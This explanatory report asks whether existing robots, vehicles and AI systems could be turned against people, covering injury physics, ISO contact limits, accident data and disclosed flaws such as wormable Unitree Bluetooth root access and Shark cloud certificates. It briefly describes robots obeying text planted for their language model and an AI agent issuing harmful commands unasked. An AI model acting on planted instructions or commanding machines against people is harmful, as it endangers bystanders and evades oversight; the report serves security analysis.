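# Could existing robots and AI systems be repurposed to harm people?

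## What is being asked, and what would a machine need to hurt someone?

Cars, factory robots, infusion pumps and vacuum cleaners all have working parts controlled by a computer, and anyone who can change the computer's software can change what those parts do. Whether someone could use such machines to hurt people depends partly on computer security and partly on mechanics, such as how heavy a machine is, where it stands, what it can sense and how long its battery lasts. In his 2012 essay *Robot Apocalypse*, Randall Munroe considered only the mechanics. Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd and once worked on robots at NASA, was answering a reader who had asked how long humanity would last if the robots rose up. He supposed that all current machines had new programming to "blindly attack us using existing technology".

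He considers each kind of machine in turn and asks what it could physically do from where it is. Laboratory robots would charge at the door and fall over. Phones could ring, buzz and perhaps hurt someone's toe by falling off a table. Most cars are parked, and few (in 2012) can tell where they are going without a driver, so they would accelerate blindly and mostly hit trees and telephone poles. The cars on the road, about ten million in the United States at any moment by his estimate, would mainly endanger the people inside them. Factory robots are the biggest, but they cannot leave the factory floor, and nobody would be within their reach once the workers had fled. Bomb-disposal robots are few and mostly in storage. He takes two cases seriously, military drones and nuclear weapons. Drones would be dangerous until their fuel and missiles ran out, though many would never get out of the hangar.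 Nuclear weapons can only be launched by people, but those people rely on computers for their information.

Munroe's essay is comic, and he says in it that he is no expert. Boing Boing's *Howto survive a robot uprising* (2012) attributed his calm to the general uselessness of robots in the field, but that is only part of the explanation. Most of the machines on his list have something that an attack would require but lack something else. For example, a factory arm is very strong but has no victim within reach, while a phone is against its owner's body all day but lacks the strength to hurt them.

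The supposition is useful because it separates control of a machine from the machine's physical limits. Munroe assumes that hostile software is running in every machine at once, which would be extraordinarily hard to achieve in practice, and he does not ask who wrote it or how it got in. The machines' bodies, batteries, sensors and locations stay the same. Better hacking will not make a machine dangerous if it is too weak or too far away to hurt anyone even under these assumptions. People near a machine that could hurt them depend on whatever keeps hostile software out. Some security engineers reason the same way about industrial sites. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021), from the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, describes a programme that assumes a skilled attacker will find a way in and looks for engineering changes that limit the damage.

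Munroe's sentence depends heavily on the word "blindly", since a machine with a camera and a competent person steering it is very different from one that lurches forward. The conditions he held fixed have also changed since 2012. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* lists self-driving cars and drones among its ordinary examples of robots. Its account of humanoids is closer to Munroe's. It describes them as ready for fairly basic work such as simple assembly and inspection, with an average selling price that ran as high as $200,000 in 2024. Limited battery life and safety concerns still keep them out of most homes.

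### Five conditions for direct harm

Stanford University defines a robot as an engineered physical entity that can sense itself or the world around it and create physical effects on that world. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, so it includes machines without AI, such as early robot vacuums and surgical instruments that a person controls from a distance (teleoperation). ChatGPT is AI but not a robot. The important component for causing injury is the actuator, a part that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a motor, valve, pump or brake. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it the mechanism by which a control system acts on its environment, and adds that the control system may be software or a human being. A motor turns the same way whether the signal comes from the maker's program, an owner with a joystick or an intruder.

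For a machine to injure someone directly, five things have to be true at once.

1. The machine has enough force. CDC's *Injury*, a definition from the US public health agency, describes injury as energy reaching the body in amounts or at rates beyond what it can tolerate, and the energy may be mechanical, thermal, electrical, chemical or radiant. Overdoses count as well. "Force" is therefore shorthand, and a small pump can have enough of it if the pump delivers a drug.

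2. A person is within reach. For a bolted-down arm this means a few metres of floor. For a car it means the seats, plus whatever stretch of road lies ahead.

3. Whoever or whatever causes the harm has write access, the ability to replace a device's software or send it commands it will obey. Looking through a device's camera is a serious intrusion, but it is not write access.

4. There is a way to aim. The machine may have sensors and software good enough to find a person, or somebody may steer it by teleoperation. Sometimes aiming is unnecessary because the person is already in position, as a driver is, or a patient connected to a pump.

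5. No safeguard stops the action. Some safeguards are interlocks, mechanisms that block a dangerous action unless a safety condition holds: a switch on the gate of a robot's cage, say, that cuts the power when the gate opens. Others are as simple as a plug that a person can pull out.

A machine's size can mislead people about whether it meets the force condition. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator, warns that robots able to carry only 3 kilograms look harmless but can still do very dangerous jobs. The danger also depends on the tool at the end of the arm and the object it is holding.

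There are several ways to get write access to a device. One is to replace its firmware, the stored software that runs its hardware. The definitions collected in NIST's *firmware* differ on whether a device can rewrite its firmware while running, but makers of connected products replace it routinely, often with an over-the-air update, which sends new software to the device through a wireless network. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, defines these updates as ones made without a cable or other local connection. Many devices accept only signed updates, which carry a cryptographic mark that lets the device check who issued them. An intruder who cannot forge the mark may still be able to send ordinary commands, and these could be enough to hurt someone if the machine has a strong enough actuator.

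If any one of the five conditions is missing, that machine cannot cause the injury at that moment. The probability that all five hold is no greater than the probability of the least likely one. The conditions are not independent, so multiplying five separate estimates would be a mistake. For example, new firmware that gives an attacker control of the motors may also remove a safeguard that existed only in the old firmware.

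The conditions also separate two kinds of threat. A harm is a capability threat if machines now in use have been shown to meet every technical condition for it, and a hypothetical threat if at least one necessary condition is an unproven assumption. Neither term covers whether anyone intends the harm.

### A robot vacuum and a moving car

Early in 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to help work out how his DJI Romo vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, so that he could drive it with a game controller. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the credentials for his own vacuum also gave him live camera feeds, microphone audio and maps from nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. According to a social media post that the magazine reproduced, he had access to more than 10,000 and could also control their movements.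 Azdoufal did not exploit the flaw, and the news site The Verge passed it on to DJI. DJI says it had already found the problem itself in late January, and it completed the fix on 10 February.

The vacuum meets a surprising number of the five conditions, but it lacks force. If the post about movement is right, one man had write access to a large part of a fleet, meaning all the devices that take updates or commands from the same maker or operator. The vacuums were in homes, a few steps from people, and had cameras that could be used to find them. The Romo weighs 4.48 kilograms, according to *Vacuum cleaners* by CHOICE, an Australian consumer organisation. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so at one metre per second, a generous estimate, the vacuum carries a little over 2 joules. A frail person might trip over it and get hurt, but that could also happen with the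 original software.

A car weighing 1,500 kilograms and moving at 35 miles per hour carries about 184,000 joules, some 80,000 times as much. The ratio overstates the difference in injury, since most of that energy stays in the car when it strikes somebody. Crash records are a better guide. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), from an American institute that insurers fund, analysed 202 crashes involving pedestrians aged 16 or over:

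| Speed at impact | Risk of at least moderate injury | Risk of serious injury | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 46% | 18% | 1% |
| 35 mph | 86% | 67% | 19% |
| 50 mph | not given | not given | over 80% |

Taller front ends made moderate and serious injuries more likely. Weight made little difference, because even a small car vastly outweighs a person.

A moving car has enough force to hurt someone, and it always has at least one person within reach, whom an attacker can hurt without aiming the car. The difficulty of getting write access protects that person, as does whatever the driver can still do by hand. Munroe counted on the steering wheel's direct mechanical link to the wheels and on the parking brake, though he admitted from experience that a car drives easily with the brake on. The same car parked in an empty garage poses almost no risk, even with the same software. Whether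 a car or robot meets the conditions therefore depends on its situation as well as its model.

The Romo case made news because of the number of devices and the ease of the takeover. It is alarming as evidence about surveillance. On bodily harm, it is relevant to write access but not to whether a machine has enough force to hurt someone.

### Where the hostile behaviour comes from

Munroe does not say who reprogrammed the machines. The answer makes no difference to the mechanics, but it affects the machines' aim and which defences would work.

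A human attacker is the familiar source. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) reports that somebody took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities within a few days in 2024, drove them around and yelled obscenities through their speakers. The Australian broadcaster had also broken into the same model to show that it had a critical flaw. Such a demonstration, usually done by researchers under stated conditions, is called a proof of concept. The attack in the US cities was real, and it amounted to harassment. A person at the controls can watch through the camera, wait and try again, which supplies much of the aim that Munroe's blind machines lacked.

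An AI system might also issue harmful commands that no person asked for. In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) asks readers to imagine an AI agent controlling a whole community's home cameras. In the case he was reporting, though, the AI was a coding tool, and a person decided what to do with the result. An AI system acting on its own would need write access, just as a burglar would, and the machine's actuators would be no stronger under its control. Munroe returned to the subject in a later comic. According to explain xkcd's *1968*, a reader-written commentary, the comic's point is that people's own actions will get them into trouble well before any sentient machine could take control. That is an opinion about which danger comes first, and it leaves open whether machines will ever take control.

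A faulty update can also endanger people without anyone intending harm. In October 2025 Chrysler recalled 24,238 Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids because over-the-air software could interrupt communication between two of the car's computers. One of them might then reset while the car was moving and cut the drive power without warning. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, records that the agency had received more than 200 complaints by 14 October. As of 15 October, Chrysler knew of no accidents or injuries. It stopped the loss of power with a change on its own servers while it worked on a permanent remedy. Signing software doesn't prevent this kind of failure, because a signature shows who issued the software, and here the issuer was the maker. But a faulty update can't be aimed at a particular person, so any harm falls on whoever happens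 to be in a dangerous position when it takes effect.

### Harm by stopping a service

The harm discussed so far is direct, meaning that energy or a substance from the machine reaches someone's body. Under the definition in the CDC's glossary, an injury can also result from too little air, water or warmth. A machine that supplies one of these can hurt people by switching off.

Munroe met this objection within days. *Bugs In The Robot Revolution* (Appel, 2012) quoted an online commenter who agreed that robots could do only limited damage to humans directly, but argued that machines did not need to. If machines stopped the equipment that ploughs and irrigates, cut off the gas, electricity and petrol, or set everyone's bank balance to zero, the commenter wrote, people would soon be fighting one another. The comment offers no evidence for how fast that would happen, but it identifies a way to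 cause harm that Munroe's essay, which focuses on machines that attack, mostly leaves out. Much of the equipment involved is run by industrial control systems, the computers that control physical processes in plants, power grids and waterworks. NIST includes in the term both the small controllers that run a single local process and the supervisory systems that manage sites spread over a wide area.

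Harming people by stopping a service requires fewer conditions than harming them directly. The attacker still needs write access and must get past the safeguards, but the machine doesn't need to exert force, be near anyone or be aimed. However, people must rely on the service, have no substitute, and go without it for long enough to suffer. The Jeep recall is a borderline case because the software only stopped something, but if another car hit the stalled Jeep from behind, the energy of the collision would cause the injuries, making the harm direct. When a ventilator stops, the harm comes from losing the service, and the patient has minutes. A town can last longer without its waterworks, so engineers have time to switch to manual control and trucks can bring water in.

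## Which machines are strong enough and close enough to injure people?

The first two conditions for direct harm, enough force and a person within reach, depend on a machine's body and location. Few robots meet both conditions well. Factory arms can kill, but their owners usually fence them off. Until recently, humanoids were too rare to matter much, but they have begun to appear in shops and theme parks.

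### How many there are, and where they work

The best count covers industrial robots. In 2025, 5 million were in use, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a summary of the World Robotics 2026 report by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade association. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) lists the main Chinese buyers as electronics plants (96,400 robots installed), car plants (78,900), and metal and machinery plants (78,700). *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026) describes the typical machine as a steel and aluminium arm on a heavy fixed base, with mains power and very little ability to sense its surroundings.

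Some of the 5 million are collaborative arms, or cobots, which are usually lighter and designed to work beside people without a fence. They made up about a tenth of new installations in 2023, by the federation's count.

For most other robots, the available figures are yearly sales, which don't show how many older machines are still running. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) carries the federation's release on service robots, which work outside manufacturing or in support of it. Suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, a category that includes warehouse carriers and delivery machines. They also sold 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly for household jobs. The release has no separate figures for vacuums or four-legged robots, and the federation surveyed 238 suppliers without scaling the results up to the whole industry. VerWey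 notes that Amazon alone reports having a million robots in operation, far more than the year's reported sales of transport and logistics robots.

Humanoids are so new that the federation counted their sales in its yearbook for the first time this year, idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026) reports. It counted about 7,000 full-size ones, meaning taller than 140 cm, sold in 2025. Shipments have grown quickly since then, but the counts differ. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from one research firm, more than 22,000 from another (Counterpoint Research), and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that a third firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, about 78% of them in China. Counterpoint's total for the first three quarters passed 38,000. That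 is still less than 1% of the number of industrial robots in use, so the differences between counts matter little here.

Where the new humanoids are used may matter more. Stanford University's review sorts their possible jobs by how much safety and dexterity each demands. The easiest are in orderly industrial settings where the robot meets only objects and other equipment, followed by jobs in workplaces with trained staff. Hospitality, retail, eldercare and home service are the hardest because the robot deals with the general public, and the review says that major technical problems must be solved before humanoids can do these jobs safely. Even so, Yicai's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese business news item on the Counterpoint figures, attributes most of the third quarter's growth to humanoids that serve the public in parks, shops and other public places. Global Times' *Humanoid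 robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) shows one giving a tea ceremony demonstration at a theme park in Zhuhai. Its maker, AgiBot, says it had built 20,000 humanoids by September.

These totals exclude cars and drones, which the federation does not class as robots. There are well over a billion cars in the world.

### Kinetic energy

Kinetic energy in joules is E = ½mv², where m is the mass in kilograms and v is the speed in metres per second. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it. The masses and speeds below are illustrative and do not describe particular models. The vacuum's speed is set at 0.3 metres per second, which is closer to an ordinary cleaning speed than the one metre per second allowed earlier for the Romo.

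| Machine | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | about 0.2 J |
| Four-legged robot | 15 kg | 3 m/s | about 70 J |
| Small humanoid | 35 kg | 2 m/s | 70 J |
| Loaded warehouse robot | 300 kg | 1.5 m/s | about 340 J |
| Car at 30 mph | 1,800 kg | 13.4 m/s | about 160,000 J |

Seventy joules is roughly the energy of a 7 kg bowling ball dropped from one metre, which could break a toe. The same ball would match the vacuum's energy after falling less than 3 millimetres. The car has over 2,000 times as much energy as the humanoid.

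The kinetic energy formula works well for a car, which does most of its damage by running into things, but less well for a robot, whose motors can keep pushing after contact. The energy they add is force multiplied by distance. An arm that pushes with 1,000 newtons, about the weight of a 100 kg man, and moves 10 centimetres delivers 100 joules even if it started from rest. If a wall or a conveyor behind the person stops them from moving away, the arm may crush them while moving so slowly that its kinetic energy is close to zero.

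A robot's tool also affects how badly it can injure someone, because a blade or drill concentrates a small force on a tiny area. The formula does not include heat, but a robot that serves tea could scald someone with hot water.

Falls are another hazard. A 35 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 60 centimetres releases about 200 joules (mass times gravity times height), nearly three times its kinetic energy when walking at 2 metres per second. It could fall on a child without any hostile programming, and an emergency stop that cuts power to the legs may cause the fall.

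A robot can also strike more than once. According to VerWey, a humanoid's battery typically holds 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours. Two kilowatt-hours is 7.2 million joules, enough for thousands of 70-joule blows even if the robot used most of it for balancing and computing. The person would probably get away, or someone would intervene, long before the battery ran down.

### How hard a robot may touch a worker

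Companies that install collaborative robot arms need a more precise measure of danger than energy, because contact with people is part of normal operation. The International Organization for Standardization published limits on both force and pressure (force per unit area) in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has since incorporated them into ISO 10218-2:2025, its safety standard for robot installations. A push of 140 newtons through a flat pad of 20 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 7 newtons per square centimetre, but through a corner one centimetre square it exerts 140, which is over the limit for the breastbone.

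The limits vary with the part of the body. These are some of the values from ISO/TS 15066:

| Part of the body | Force limit, sustained contact | Pressure limit, sustained contact | Force limit, brief blow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | no allowance |
| Middle of the forehead | 130 N | 130 N/cm² | no allowance |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 220 N |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 N | 120 N/cm² | 280 N |
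| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Shin | 130 N | 220 N/cm² | 260 N |
| Thigh | 220 N | 250 N/cm² | 440 N |

Sustained contact includes clamping, where the person cannot pull away. The body can recoil from a brief blow, so the specification doubles the limits for every part of the body except the head. The pressure limits draw on tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt.

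The specification also gives a way to convert a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k and assumes that the energy of the collision goes into compressing it. The peak force is then F = v√(μk), where v is the relative speed of the robot and the body part, and μ is their combined effective mass, the product of the two masses divided by their sum.

For the chest, the specification uses an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the whole 35 kg humanoid walks into someone's chest at 2 metres per second, μ is about 18.7 kg and the peak force is about 1,370 newtons, nearly five times the limit for a brief blow. It would have to slow to about 0.4 metres per second to comply. The vacuum hitting a shin, which has an effective mass of 75 kg and a stiffness of 60,000 newtons per metre, produces about 140 newtons, a little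 over half the limit. These figures are rough because the model was built for robot arms, and a real humanoid would bend at the joints or topple.

The limits are based on the onset of pain, which comes well before a fracture. Staying within them can show that a machine is mild, but a machine can exceed them without injuring anyone. Whether an arm meets the limits also depends on how an installer has set it up. Many collaborative arms could move faster or push harder with different controller settings, so an arm that is harmless at its approved settings may not be harmless at others. A safety assessment that assumed a smooth gripper is of little use for judging the same arm with a blade attached.

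### What accidents show

Accidents are better evidence of how badly robots can injure people. The main American study of deaths is Larry Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for keywords that indicated a robot and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In most cases, a robot running under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance on the robot. The count is a minimum because a keyword search misses deaths whose records don't mention a robot, and the census covers only people at work.

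The maintenance deaths are the most informative for the question of hostile software. During maintenance, a person goes inside the fence and comes within reach of a very strong machine. The robots in these cases killed people by making an ordinary movement with someone in the way, without needing to locate the person.

Nonfatal injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers must send to OSHA after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, with 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. Even a wheeled machine without an arm or tool can break bones by running into someone or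 trapping a foot. The reports leave out many states that run their own safety programmes, so these numbers are also too low.

Both totals are small beside the thousands of Americans who die at work every year, but they don't measure the risk from reprogrammed robots. They cover machines running their makers' software, mostly behind fences, around trained workers who had reason to be careful. The severity of the injuries carries over to an attack, but their frequency depends on the safeguards, which an attacker would be trying to defeat.

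### The lawsuit over Figure's humanoid

Humanoids have no comparable accident record, because until recently there were so few of them. The best-known evidence about their strength is an allegation in a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a California company that builds general-purpose humanoids. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued the company in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns in its rush to market, then fired him days after he took them to executives.

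According to the complaint, he warned the chief executive and chief engineer that September that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports his claim that impact tests on the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull. The complaint also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. Futurism reports that the gash in the steel door was a quarter of an inch deep. Robotics and Automation News reports three-quarters of an inch but cites Futurism for the incident, so the larger number is probably a mistake.

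Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. The case appears unresolved, with no reported ruling or settlement, and the test data are not public.

The claim about force is at least physically plausible. In the ISO model, a head has an effective mass of 4.4 kg and a stiffness of 150,000 newtons per metre. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg, swinging at 5 metres per second, would hit it with about 3,000 newtons, and some skulls have fractured at similar forces in laboratory tests. But the arm's effective mass and speed are assumptions, and the model is unreliable so far above the pain threshold. A court could also find that Figure fired Gruendel unfairly without deciding how hard the robot can hit. For now, the hardware of a full-size humanoid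 can probably cause a serious injury, but the evidence is weaker than for factory arms or cars.

### Force, mobility and closeness compared

A person who is awake and able to walk can get away from a fixed arm by taking a few steps back, and from most vacuums by stepping over them. Machines that are both strong and mobile are harder to escape, and cars are the only ones already common in public. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume that the machine is working and that nothing stops it.

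| Machine | Force | Mobility | Closeness to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | Very high; has killed workers | None beyond the arm's reach | Low in normal running, high during maintenance |
| Collaborative arm | Low at approved settings; higher with a sharp tool or looser limits | Usually none | High, in a shared workspace |
| Humanoid | Moderate to high, from blows, crushing or falls | Can walk, within the limits of balance and battery | Low in fenced work areas, high in shops and parks |
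| Four-legged robot | Moderate; could knock a person down | High, including rough ground and many stairs | Usually low, on inspection rounds and patrols |
| Robot vacuum | Very low; mainly a tripping hazard | One floor of a home | Very high |
| Warehouse or delivery robot | Moderate to high, depending on the load; mobile robots have broken legs and feet | Good on flat ground | Moderate in warehouses, high on pavements |
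| Car | Extreme | High wherever there are roads | Very high, for occupants and people on the street |

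## Who can change a robot's software, and from how far away?

An attacker needs write access to a strong robot before they can use it against someone standing next to it. If getting that access requires opening the robot's casing, the attacker is probably someone already in the room, and most people in the room have simpler ways to hurt someone. An attacker who can get access through the manufacturer's servers can be on another continent.

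### Routes to write access

| Route | Where the attacker has to be | What normally keeps them out |
|---|---|---|
| Physical contact | At the machine, with a cable, a memory card or tools | Locks, casings, other people |
| Short-range radio, mainly Bluetooth | Usually within a few tens of metres | Pairing and encryption keys |
| Local network | On the same Wi-Fi or wired network, or in control of another device that is | The Wi-Fi password and the robot's own login |
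| The maker's cloud service | Anywhere with an internet connection | Account checks on the maker's servers |
| The maker, or an insider there | Anywhere, with the maker's own authority | Company controls and the law |
| A supplier of parts or code | Anywhere, often before the machine is sold | The maker's checks on work it did not do itself |

An attacker's distance from a robot is only a rough guide to how hard the attack is, because attackers can combine routes. Someone who takes over a home router from abroad gains access to the local network. Someone can also buy one robot, take it apart and use what they find to attack robots elsewhere.

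A robot's maker sends out new software as part of its job, so owners have to trust it not to misuse that access. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a deliberate back door from a careless flaw. Andreas Makris, a security researcher, found a back door in one robot from the Chinese company Unitree, then found another serious flaw in 2025. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, he asks whether the company was introducing such flaws on purpose or through sloppy work, and calls both answers equally bad.

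Few robot makers write all their own software, so attackers may also be able to reach a robot through its maker's suppliers. Researchers experimenting with the security layer of ROS 2, a widely used toolkit for building robot software, have shown that an attack through the software supply chain could steal secret keys and compromise the control of an autonomous vehicle. The flaws found in commercial robots over the past year or so are more ordinary ones involving radio, networks and cloud accounts, and an attacker could exploit them without an accomplice inside the company.

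### Replacing the software or misleading it

An attacker can also manipulate a robot through its inputs, without changing its software. A robot that navigates by camera or satellite signal may act on a misleading image or a false position, and one that takes instructions through a language model may obey text that a stranger has left where the robot will read it. A check for software tampering will not detect these attacks because the program is unchanged.

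An attacker who feeds a robot false input can make it do only what its program already allows, and the effect usually ends when the false input does. Replacement software can raise a speed limit, ignore a stop command and remain after a restart. An intruder who sends ordinary commands has a level of control between these two, directing the robot without changing its program.

A badly written program may run a piece of its input as an instruction. An attacker can then take complete control of a robot by sending it a false message, as happened with Unitree's robots.

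### Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs

Makris and another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, disclosed the flaw they had found on 20 September 2025. It affected two humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2. An attacker had to be within Bluetooth range and know encryption keys that Unitree had built into the robots' firmware, which Makris had published in July. The flaw gave the attacker root access, the highest level of control over a computer. The researchers' published proof of concept only restarted the robot, but Makris said an attacker could install hidden software that blocked later updates.

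The researchers called the flaw "wormable", meaning that a hijacked robot could look for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range and take them over without a person's help. They had first contacted Unitree in May, and by their account the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners in the meantime to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that owners would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

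One flaw could affect such different robots because they run closely related software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws, traces the firmware of all Unitree models to a single codebase. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10, but it uses a version of the standard scoring system that does not account for physical injury, so a flaw in a walking robot can get the same score as one in an office printer. Version 4.0 of the system has an optional safety rating, but the entry's score for that version was still pending in January 2026.

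Almost a year later, Olivier Laflamme found two more ways to get root access, this time to the computer that controls the movement of the G1 EDU, a version of the smaller humanoid for developers. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that both require the attacker to be close to the robot. One uses a cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi network. The other combines Bluetooth with Unitree's cloud service, which would give any logged-in customer the secret key of somebody else's robot without checking who owned it.

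Laflamme tested whether a takeover could spread, using two G1 robots in one room. Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before he published on 27 August. He said this broke the method he had used, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). An attacker would now need an account linked to the target robot, or would need to already have its key. The cloud change could not block attacks by cable or Wi-Fi. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that blocks the takeover, though Laflamme had not checked it himself. Unitree paid him $6,700 in rewards and gave him a friendlier response than Makris and Finisterre received.

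The test with two robots shows that one G1 could infect another. How far an infection would spread depends on how often G1s come within Bluetooth range of each other, which will happen more often as more humanoids are used in shops and parks.

The two discoveries show that outsiders can gain write access to a commercial humanoid, so assessments of the danger from these robots should not assume that only trusted people will control the software. Neither discovery shows that a hijacked humanoid could find and hit a person, which is a separate problem.

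### Vacuums that could command each other

A researcher who goes by tokay0 found a flaw in Shark's robot vacuums that could be exploited from much farther away. Each vacuum carried a digital certificate, a file that proves its identity to the company's cloud service, which ran on Amazon's servers. The service gave these certificates far too much authority, so someone who extracted the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region, a group of data centres that may serve a large area. The attacker needed physical access to one vacuum, which could be their own, but not to the target.

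Tokay0 tried it on two vacuums he had bought. He got control of the second one, and on models with the right hardware he could also get the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He then watched one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of them gave a reply linked to the command feature.

An estimated 674,000 vacuums were exposed, but tokay0 did not take them over, and there is no public evidence that anyone else did. James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, reported on 17 July that the flaw was still open, four months after tokay0 had told the company. Shark's owner, SharkNinja, says it has since fixed the problem completely, and tokay0 dates the patch to 20 July. Because the mistake was in the cloud service, the company could correct it for every vacuum at once, without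 owners having to install anything.

Fixes that require new software on the device itself are less certain to arrive. DJI sent its patches for the Romo automatically, according to *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026). But the official instructions for updating two Eufy vacuums were wrong at first. In September 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that outsiders could run commands or programs on the Omni C20 and the X10 Pro, and told owners of both to install version 1.6.4 or later. The agency corrected this on 27 October, according to the Japanese news report *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The C20 needed only version 1.4.6, but the X10 Pro needed 3.1.36. For about a month, anyone who had an X10 Pro with a version between 1.6.4 and 3.1.36 could have read the official notice and wrongly concluded that it was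 safe.

### A robot dog with an open control page

The Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. An advisory from INCIBE describes three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of its controller app, all of which require the attacker to be on the robot's own network or connected to it:

- Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch its cameras, steer it and change its sensor settings.
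- A modified copy of the app could join a session alongside the real operator without being noticed.
- An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and stop them from taking back control.

The advisory lists no fix, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

These flaws give an attacker write access without any change to the firmware. The robot's software works as designed but cannot verify who is sending commands. An attacker who can see through the cameras while steering can also aim the robot to some extent. The attacker must first get onto the robot's Wi-Fi, and how hard that is depends on the password and on how close a stranger can get. It may be very hard if the robot patrols a fenced military base. The third flaw also removes a safeguard, because an operator who sees the robot misbehave would normally stop it.

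### Counting the flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The group's first analysis used records up to 16 November, and Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the main results:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
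| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could have serious physical safety effects | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 records required someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 probably required the attacker to already have some access to the machine, such as a user account, since that is the other category in the usual scoring system. For AI software, 90% of the flaws had a confirmed fix, a far higher share than for robots.

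The 897 in the first row includes both flaws that an attacker can use from another country and flaws that work only from nearby, such as from the next room. Even when a flaw is listed as usable "over a network", a stranger may not be able to reach a robot behind a home router, because the phrase describes only how the attack travels.

The table also doesn't show how many flaws are remotely attackable, unfixed and physically dangerous all at once, which are the ones that would matter most for bodily harm. Multiplying the percentages would not give that number, since the properties may not be independent, but the counts set limits. Of the 255 robot flaws recorded, 167 need no login and 128 have no confirmed fix. Those add up to 295, so at least 40 flaws must have both properties. The number that have both and could also have serious physical effects is somewhere from 0 to 81.

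Those 81 are based on the group's own judgement, and it stresses that they are not proven attacks. The group had to use its judgement because the standard public list of flaws was not designed to record such things. According to *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, an older forum post about a similar project, the list gave each flaw a number, a short description and some references, but no information on its impact or how to fix it. If no fix is confirmed, the maker may therefore have never fixed the flaw, or may have fixed it without telling anyone. Even when a fix is confirmed, owners may not have installed it.

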